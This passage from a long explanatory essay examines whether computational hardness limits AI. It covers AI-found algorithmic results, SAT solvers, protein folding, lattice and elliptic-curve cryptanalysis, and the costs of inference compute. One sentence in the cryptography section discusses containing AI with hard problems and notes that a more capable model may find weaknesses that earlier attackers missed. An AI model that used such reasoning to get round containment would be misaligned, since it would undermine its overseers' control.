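where m is the number of clauses and each O stands for an unstated constant. The first factor is only polynomial, so what matters is the exponent of 2. This is n multiplied by a constant and by the ratio log log n / √(log n). As n grows, the ratio shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every possible c.

It shrinks extremely slowly, as the table shows (using logarithms to base 2).

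| Number of variables, n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 1 trillion | 0.84 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.71 |
| 10⁸⁰ (roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe) | 0.49 |

If the unstated constant were 1, the new formula would overtake the 1985 method at about 5 × 10²⁵ variables. If the constant were 2, the formula would not even beat trying every setting until there were more than 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

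The actual algorithm shows a gain only on even larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search until the formula has 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The simpler version in the main part of OpenAI's paper needs at least 2^(10^10) variables before it improves on exhaustive search. No computer could store such a formula.

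OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to check and study the proof. Their verdict does not seem to be out yet, and the headline of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described it as pending on 7 November. But the result no longer depends on their verdict. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, and Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted their own 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

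### What the refutation changed

Researchers had used the two hypotheses to prove that many other problems are hard, but those proofs can no longer rely on them. If the original hypothesis were true, finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people would take exponentially many steps in n. If the strong version were true, finding the smallest number of single-letter edits that turn one text of length n into another would take roughly n² steps. So would some versions of attention, the operation that language models use to relate words to one another.

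Their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out. The new method also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, even in theory. Using it would require translating the map into a formula, and a natural translation has one variable for each combination of a stop and a position in the route, which makes n² variables for n stops. The exponent for a formula of that size is n² times a slowly shrinking ratio, which is far more than the n in Held and Karp's 2ⁿ. The method doesn't speed up the subset sum problem either, where the task is to find out whether some of n given numbers add up to a given total. The best methods for that problem still take about 2^(n/2) steps.

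Other conjectures failed in the same month. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), by Gasarch, describes two of them. The first was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps, but Anthropic found a method that takes n^1.9992. The second was that finding the shortest distance between every pair of places in a network of n places takes essentially n³ steps, but Anthropic reduced this to n^2.9995 for whole-number distances. For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Gasarch suggests conjecturing n^1.5 as the new limit, at least until an AI finds a faster method.

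Theorists had been fairly confident in some of these assumptions. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be sure of the strong hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. Ten years later, the strong hypothesis has been refuted and the Unique Games Conjecture has been proved. Aaronson responded to the refutation by lowering his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

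Pessimists about AI can no longer cite a conjecture that seemed to support them, but no machine has become more capable as a result. The conjecture was never much use for predicting which formulas a computer could solve.

### Satisfiability solvers

While most theorists believed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, engineers were routinely solving formulas with millions of variables. Most of their programs, known as SAT solvers, use a method that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and guesses again. Suppose it has already guessed the values of 1,000 variables and now tries making A true, and that the formula contains these clauses:

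- not A, or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

If A is true, the first two clauses force B and C to be true, which makes the last clause false. A simple program would reverse its guess about A, but might repeat the mistake under many other combinations of the 1,000 earlier guesses. A modern solver traces the contradiction to the guesses that caused it. Here it was caused only by the guess about A, so the solver adds "not A" to the formula as a new clause, which eliminates half of all possible settings.

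The method is extremely slow in the worst case. When a formula has no solution, the clauses the solver learns amount to a proof of this in a simple logical system called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some short formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs. One such formula encodes the claim that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no more than one in each. The claim is obviously false and the formula has only 420 variables, but a standard solver with no special technique for counting would take impossibly long to show that it has no solution. Random formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable are also hard, and solvers can fail on ones with several hundred variables.

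Industrial formulas are usually much easier than these. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman found part of the reason, which is that many practical formulas have a small "backdoor", a set of variables that, once set correctly, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. One formula for planning deliveries had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. There are 4,096 ways to set 12 variables, whereas the number of ways to set all 6,783 has more than 2,000 digits. The size of the backdoor is an example of the small feature k in van Rooij's lenient definition of tractability. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which industrial formulas will be easy.

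People also use solvers in practice when an approximation isn't good enough. In 1994 Intel's Pentium chip turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions, about one in nine billion random ones by the company's estimate. Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the error, which random tests would probably have missed. A solver can check every possible input at once by showing that no setting of the variables makes a circuit violate its specification. This works well for many circuits, but those that multiply are notoriously difficult.

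Exact search has also settled mathematical questions, including one that a nearly correct solution would not have answered. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, and a solver running on 800 processor cores ruled them all out in about two days.

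### The simplex method

The simplex method has a similar history, but theorists understand it better. It solves linear programs, such as choosing how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit within limits on materials and labour. Profit and the use of these resources must both rise in proportion to the quantities made. The choices within the limits form a shape with flat faces, and if there is a best choice, at least one corner is a best choice. George Dantzig's method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better corner until no neighbouring corner is better.

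The simplex method solves linear programs by moving between corners of the region that satisfies the constraints. In practice the number of moves is usually only a few times the number of constraints. In 1972, however, Victor Klee and George Minty designed a distorted n-dimensional cube on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published a method that always solves linear programs in polynomial time, but it was far slower than simplex on real problems. Choosing software by worst-case running time would therefore have meant choosing the slower program.

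Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy in 2001 with an idea they called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst possible input, and then small random errors of typical size σ change every number in it. If T is the number of steps, the smoothed running time is

the maximum, over inputs x, of the average, over errors g, of T(x + σg)

with the numbers in x scaled so that they are at most about 1. When σ is zero, this is the worst case. When σ is very large, the errors drown out the opponent's input, and the result is an average over random inputs.

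Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the random errors added to the input. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts improved the dependence on σ to roughly 1/√σ, so errors 10,000 times smaller make the bound only about 100 times larger. The inputs that make the method slow depend on numerical coincidences that a small disturbance destroys, and real prices and measurements already contain such disturbances.

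This explanation is only partial, because real linear programs contain many exact zeros (most products don't use most materials), and random errors would turn these zeros into other numbers. Noise also doesn't make every hard problem easy. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking studied problems that consist of many yes-or-no choices, such as which items to pack, and proved that noise makes such a problem easy only if some method, possibly randomised, is already fast whenever the numbers involved are small. The knapsack problem meets this condition, since the courier's list of possible totals is short when the values are small. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so by the same theorem noise doesn't make it easy unless randomised methods can solve all of NP quickly.

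### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

Biologists usually assume that a protein settles into its lowest-energy shape. To study how hard that shape is to find, theorists model the chain as beads on a grid. In a popular version, each bead either avoids water or doesn't, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding beads that are not neighbours on the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and another group proved the same for two dimensions. Ron Unger and John Moult had proved a similar result for a different model in 1993 and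 concluded that an efficient general method was unlikely to exist. Protein folding then became a standard example of a practical problem that computers could not solve, and Naam included some cases of it among the exponentially difficult problems.

In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

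The theorems are still true, but they apply to any sequence of beads, while AlphaFold's task was to predict the shapes of proteins that evolved. Evolution tends to eliminate proteins that don't fold reliably, because they are useless or harmful, so those that remain are far from a random sample. AlphaFold also didn't have to search for the lowest energy. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 known shapes, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape.

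A lack of computing power doesn't seem to have held the field back. The main training took about 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores, which was not much for a large AI company in 2020. But laboratories had taken half a century to collect the known shapes, and the network's design was new.

AlphaFold 2 also left much of the problem open. Its predictions were confident for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and many of the others belong to stretches with no fixed shape. It usually gives a single shape even for proteins that switch between several. It doesn't show the path the chain takes as it folds, and it poorly predicts what happens when one amino acid changes. A proof that some version of these tasks is also NP-hard would reveal little about whether a program can do them for human proteins, which might depend much more on having more data.

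### Cryptography

Cryptographers look for problems that are as hard as possible, whereas evolution doesn't select for proteins that are hard to predict. Cryptography provides the best evidence for the view that computational hardness limits any intelligence.

A code needs nearly every key to be hard to find, and NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Cryptographers therefore want a one-way function, f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random x of length n and publishes f(x). For any fast method of finding an input with the same output, even one that uses randomness, and for every fixed c, the probability of success must fall below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

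A code based on an NP-hard problem can still be easy to break, because the cases it uses may be easy. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard in general. The sender picked some numbers from a public list and sent their total, so reading the message meant working out which numbers added up to it. To let the recipient decrypt messages, Merkle and Hellman started with a list for which this was easy and disguised it. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to get around the disguise, which broke the code without solving subset sum in general.

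RSA, another code from the 1970s, has done much better. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied to get a public number. Multiplying them takes a tiny fraction of a second. In 2020 researchers needed about 2,700 years of processor-core time to factor an 829-bit number, and the standard estimate for the best known method implies that a typical 2,048-bit key would take about 200 billion times as long. Most theorists doubt that factoring is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that it is hard at all, so our confidence in RSA comes from decades of failed attacks by people with strong reasons to succeed.

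A large quantum computer could break RSA, as Peter Shor showed in 1994, though nobody has built one large enough. The US standards agency NIST has therefore chosen replacements, most of them based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical scheme, the secret is a list of numbers. The public key contains many sums, each made by multiplying the secret numbers by known values, adding the results and then adding a small random error. School algebra could recover the secret from exact sums, but every known method takes far too long when the errors are included.

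Lattices also have a theoretical advantage. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a fast method for typical cases of one lattice problem would give a fast method for the worst cases of a related problem. So if the related problem is hard in the worst case, the first is hard in typical cases. That worst-case hardness is still an assumption, because the related problem is an approximate one that nobody has shown to be NP-hard.

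### AI attacks on codes in 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a new attack, which needs a quantum computer, on the kind of lattice used in two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare.

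*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), puts the attack's running time at n^O(log n) for a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n. This is much closer to polynomial than to exponential. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes CIRG as a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

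CIRG found that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards, vastly more than older attacks need. The formula n^(log n) gives only 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256, the value in both standards, and a well-funded attacker could manage that many on ordinary computers. But this short formula hides other large factors, and the full exponent also grows with the number of components. The standards also gain strength by adding components, not by increasing n, so the theoretical improvement doesn't apply directly to them. As with OpenAI's method for 3-SAT, the asymptotic running time is almost no help in predicting the running time at the sizes people use.

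CIRG expects others to improve the attack. It also mentions that researchers have used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. However, Anthropic's models found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and the three other papers strengthened the case for using those lattices.

A more serious discovery came to light in the same week. On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum codes, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The advisory, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, mentions recent discoveries by AI companies that affect codes in current use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company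 had independently discovered flaws in codes that internet users rely on today. The flaws are in the mathematics of the codes, not in the software. The companies withheld the details, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by mid-2027.

The New York Times then reported that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, according to Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026). This family of codes dates from the 1980s and protects web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the flaw affects only a weaker version, but that attackers could exploit it without a quantum computer.

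These results weaken the hardness position somewhat. People had studied elliptic curves for decades without finding this weakness, so a long record of failed human attacks is weaker evidence of hardness than it was a year ago. Anyone who wants to contain AI with hard problems, as Adams does, has to trust that a more capable model won't find what earlier attackers missed. However, when the same models were used to attack several codes, failures as well as successes were reported. CIRG asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each. Such records would be some of the best available evidence about which problems are hard for a machine that is better at mathematics than its designers.

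### One solver, two kinds of formula

Where the inputs come from can matter more than the type of problem, as SAT solvers show. Engineers can write "this circuit never gives a wrong answer" as a formula, and cryptographers can do the same with "this key turns this message into that code". Both are satisfiability problems. A solver may handle a circuit formula with millions of variables in an afternoon, yet make no useful progress on one for a full-strength cipher with tens of thousands. Engineers built the circuit from parts they could understand, and a solver can exploit that structure. The cipher's designers mixed every bit of the key with every other bit so that nobody could tell whether a partial guess was correct.

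Most of the tasks that Naam and Gwern argue about, such as designing drugs, chips and better AI, resemble the circuit in that nobody chooses the inputs to defeat the machine. This removes the strongest reason to expect typical cases to be hard. They may still be hard, because hard problems also occur in nature. Molten glass, for example, cools into a disordered solid because its atoms don't reach the lowest-energy crystal arrangement in the time available. A program can predict how glass behaves without finding that arrangement, but designing the best possible material might require a search that no natural process has completed.

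## How a system should spend limited computing time

Anyone looking for a better material, a shorter route or a stronger chess move could always look longer. People often settle for an approximate answer because they can't find the exact one, but even when they can, waiting for it can be a mistake. An ambulance dispatcher who spends ten minutes finding the shortest route does worse than one who immediately picks a decent route.

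### From satisficing to anytime algorithms

Economists traditionally modelled people as perfectly rational, always choosing the option with the highest expected value given what they know. In the 1950s Herbert Simon objected that real people have too little time and brainpower for this. He argued that they "satisfice", meaning they set a standard in advance and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000. This explains why a search stops, but the seller still needs some way to choose between holding out for £300,000 and for £320,000.

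In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested a more general rule, which he called "type II rationality". Under this rule, a rational agent maximises the expected value of its decision minus the value of the time and effort spent deciding.

To follow Good's rule, a program needs to have an answer ready whenever it stops. In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz, and separately Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, studied algorithms that return better answers the longer they run, which Dean and Boddy called anytime algorithms. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic for delivery routes is an anytime algorithm because it always has a complete route ready, whereas Held and Karp's exact method has none until it finishes.

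### When to stop

The net value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the delay. So a computation that can't change the decision isn't worth doing.

Suppose that after t seconds an anytime algorithm's answer has a quality of 1 − e^(−t/10), where 1 is perfect. The remaining error then halves about every seven seconds. If a perfect answer is worth 100 and each second of delay costs 1, the net value is

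V(t) = 100 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) − t

After t seconds, further computing adds value at a rate of 10 × e^(−t/10) per second. The system should stop when this rate falls to 1, the value lost with each second of computing. This happens at t = 10 × ln 10, or about 23 seconds.

| Time | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 39% | 34 |
| 10 seconds | 63% | 53 |
| 23 seconds | 90% | 67 |
| 46 seconds | 99% | 53 |
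| 69 seconds | 99.9% | 31 |
| 100 seconds | almost 100% | 0 |

The 23rd second improves the answer by 1.05 and the 24th by 0.95, which is less than a second of computing time is worth. An agent that keeps computing until its answer reaches 99.9% quality loses more than half the value it could have had by stopping after the 23rd second.

With a computer twice as fast, the agent should stop after 15 seconds, at 95% quality and a net value of 80. That is 13 more than on the original computer, so computing speed was limiting the result. With a computer ten times as fast as the original, the agent should stop after less than five seconds, with a net value of 94, and doubling the speed again would add only about 2. If each second of delay subtracted 10 or more from the value of the answer, an agent on the original computer should answer immediately.

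### Deciding how long to think

An agent that works out when to stop computing spends time on that calculation. It should also work out how long to spend on that calculation, which takes more time, and so on without end. This regress is a serious problem for Good's rule if we apply it to every decision separately. A chess program, for instance, might have to examine lines of play to know which ones are worth examining.

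A rough rule for when to stop is often good enough. In the example, stopping at any time between 18 and 30 seconds gives a net value of at least 65, and the maximum is 67. So if a simple rule stops the agent within that range, choosing the time more carefully would add at most 2. The rule requires a rough estimate of how the agent's answers improve with time, which a designer can get by running the algorithm on many past problems.

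In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offered a more fundamental solution, which was to stop optimising individual decisions and optimise the agent's program instead. Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected value of everything the agent does in the environments E when it runs program l. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

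l_opt = the l in L_M for which V(l, M, E) is highest

The regress disappears because V already accounts for any time the program spends deciding how long to think. Such an agent will make mistakes, but no other program would do better overall on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a program that eventually finds the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. They write that in chess, such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

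A best program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet say which of them plays the best chess.

They did find the best programs for simpler cases, such as a machine that sorts post. The machine has several procedures for reading an address, each with a known running time and quality. If a result loses a fixed amount of value for each second it takes, the best program runs only the procedure whose quality minus that loss is highest. This is the same rule as in the stopping example. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time.

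Uncertainty about the deadline can change which procedure is best. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is certain to come at ten seconds, the machine should use the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its average quality is 0.21. The 5-second procedure averages 0.25, and so does running all three in order of speed.

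A program can also do quite well without knowing the deadline. It can run the same method repeatedly with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and so on. The 16-second run ends 31 seconds after the start. If the deadline comes just before that, the program still has the result of the 8-second run, which used just over a quarter of the available time. A computer four times as fast would therefore make up for not knowing the deadline.

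Bounded optimality still requires a designer with limited time to find the program, but the designer does this only once, while the program may make millions of decisions. The program is also only as good as the designer's assumptions about E, so one that is ideal for one kind of post may be a poor choice when the post changes.

### Solved and unsolved games

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, which is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. The project had begun in 1989 and at times used 200 computers.

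In 1994, the same group's program, Chinook, had won the world title for play between people and machines. So working out the result of perfect play from the opening position took 13 years longer than building a program that played better than anyone alive.

Chess has very roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, and Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. A computer fast enough to check every checkers position in one second would need about 30 million billion years to check every chess position. Researchers have complete tables only for chess positions with up to seven of the 32 pieces. Nobody has solved either game from its starting position, yet programs play both far better than people.

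Most chess programs look some moves ahead and then estimate who is winning in each position they reach. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining about two trillion positions. A method called alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as one strong reply shows it to be worse than an alternative. In the best case, this cuts the number to about three million. The number of positions still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but, as Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), pruning halves the exponent.

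A better estimate of who is winning can save even more computing time. Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them with formulas that people had written. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as the chess program Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

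In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind removed the search during play. They trained a network on ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the moves, and the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online. But Stockfish had done a great deal of search to produce those evaluations, and training let the network reuse the results in every later game. Similarly, a designer does the work of finding a bounded-optimal program once, before the program is used.

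Learning doesn't completely replace search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A learned evaluation can also be badly wrong in positions unlike those it was trained on, as Kellin Pelrine showed by repeatedly beating a leading Go program. A program that follows the proof for checkers doesn't have this weakness.

### Is a language model limited by the cost of one token?

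A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of work per token whether the question is easy or hard.

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that the amount of computation a language model performs on a prompt limits the tasks it can complete. If a prompt has N tokens and the model uses d numbers to represent each one, standard attention takes about N² × d operations. They found that a small Llama model performs 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt. The model can't complete a task that needs more steps than it performs. They conclude that if a prompt includes a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

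Sikka and Sikka also apply this to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work, because checking can be as hard as the task. For example, an agent would have to examine about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a 20-stop route is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative.

Their proof relies on the 1965 time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that some problems can't be solved without more time. The theorem doesn't show that the paper's own examples are among those problems. One example is multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers. The prompt must include both grids, so its length N is at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps of the schoolbook method. Another example is finding the shortest 20-stop route, which Held and Karp's method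 does in about 400 million steps, a tiny part of the 109 billion operations that the small Llama model performs on 17 tokens. A model may not be able to use its operations for these calculations, but the operation counts alone don't rule it out.

More seriously, the argument counts only the operations in one step, not those in the whole answer. The small Llama model uses about 6.4 billion operations per token, so if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning it performs at least 64 trillion. It can also read what it has written, so the text serves as working memory.

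Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning helps, because the model still performs the same basic operation for every token and many tasks would need far more tokens than it can write. The first argument would also rule out long calculations on a laptop, whose processor does a limited amount of work in each step. The second is correct for tasks that take exponentially many steps, but that limit applies to every computer. They mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, on which Apple researchers found that reasoning models fail as the stack grows. The shortest solution for 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, but a program only a few lines long can print them all.

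### What written reasoning adds

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers immediately. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Suppose someone swaps five cups around many times, and a model has to say where each one ends up. On the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class, NC¹, no transformer can answer this question immediately for every list of swaps.

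The transformer can do enough operations for this task, but it does most of them at the same time. Its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another, and following the cups takes more such steps as the list of swaps grows. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, it needs only one easy step per swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer allowed to write a number of tokens polynomial in the input length can solve all the problems in P and no others. Written reasoning therefore removes the barrier for every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, solving NP-hard problems exactly still takes more than a polynomial number of tokens in the worst case.

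These theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it. They also assume an idealised form of attention and numbers whose precision increases with the length of the text. Real models make mistakes, and over thousands of steps even rare ones add up unless the model checks its work.

Writing out every step is also very expensive. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol's output at $10 per million tokens. At one token per step, the 400 million steps of Held and Karp's method for 20 stops would cost $4,000. If the model instead writes a short program, an ordinary computer can run it in under half a second. An agent that can run code can do whatever its computer can do, so the limit that Sikka and Sikka describe doesn't apply to it.

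### How accuracy rises with inference compute

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rose in a straight line with inference compute. Ord pointed out in the Forethought essay that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Bradley Brown and colleagues got similar curves by running models up to thousands of times on the same problems and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ord thought o1 probably did better than this repeated sampling, but the published chart didn't show that it did.

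A mixture of easy and hard problems could explain the straight lines. If each attempt at a problem has a small probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is about 1 − e^(−pk), the same kind of curve as in the stopping example. Suppose a fifth of the problems in a test have a 1 in 10 chance of success per attempt, another fifth have a 1 in 100 chance, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then raises the test score by about 20 percentage points until no problems are left, even though the chance of solving any single problem levels off quickly.

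How much to spend depends on what a correct answer is worth. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points of accuracy, and a correct answer is worth W dollars. At a spending level of C dollars, an extra dollar adds W × 0.1 / (2.3 × C) dollars of expected value. The best amount to spend is the C at which this equals one dollar, which is about 4.3% of W, or 43 cents for a $10 answer and $43 for a $1,000 answer. Long reasoning may therefore be worth buying for a valuable question even if steeply rising costs rule it out for a routine one.

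In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better training. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed it was trained from. The table shows the gains in percentage points on three tests of mathematics and science.

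| Test | Gain with equally long reasoning | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive. This evidence comes from only one pair of models from one company, and the two effects are hard to separate because, as Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of long reasoning.

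### What a further gain costs

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that use unfamiliar puzzles people find fairly easy. In the first two versions, a system gets a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, publishes what each system costs to run.

In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first test with a low compute setting and 88% with a high one. The high setting seemed to cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $3. Ord (2025) reported the following April that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the low setting from $20 to $200. The high setting therefore presumably cost about $30,000. On those figures, raising the score by 12 percentage points multiplied the cost by 150.

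Ord's best guess in the Forethought essay was that an AI system would score above 88% at a human level of cost in less than six years. It took about a year and a half. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a Chinese model released in July 2026 scored 89% at two cents per puzzle. Ord correctly described how much extra accuracy costs for one model, but that curve was a poor guide to how long the accuracy would stay expensive. Test scores may exaggerate the improvement because, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on such tests.

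On the second, harder test, the DeepSeek model scored 46% at its low effort setting, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum effort, which cost four cents per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores generally level off as reasoning time increases.

Longer tasks show diminishing returns too. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate how much AI agents cost per hour of human work. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most economical and $13 an hour near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks that take people 45 minutes and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an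 hour and a half.

These estimates are probably too high. Ord notes that METR based its prices for GPT-5 and o3 on the expensive o1. Ord's method also divides the maximum spending per task by the time horizon, although a model may finish many tasks for much less.

AI can cost more per task without becoming less affordable. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $3 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $30. If an engineer charges $120 an hour, both models cost 2.5% as much as the engineer, even though the cost per task has risen tenfold.

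### When more thinking costs less

The third ARC test consists of small games without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort. It also compares two harnesses, which are programs that connect the model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward, while the other also keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

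| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

With the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum improved the score by 24 percentage points and nearly halved the cost. The model used more computation per move but needed far fewer moves, so it used less computation overall. In the stopping example, thinking for longer always uses more computation, because the agent makes only one decision. When an agent makes many decisions in a row, a better early decision can reduce the computation needed for the rest.

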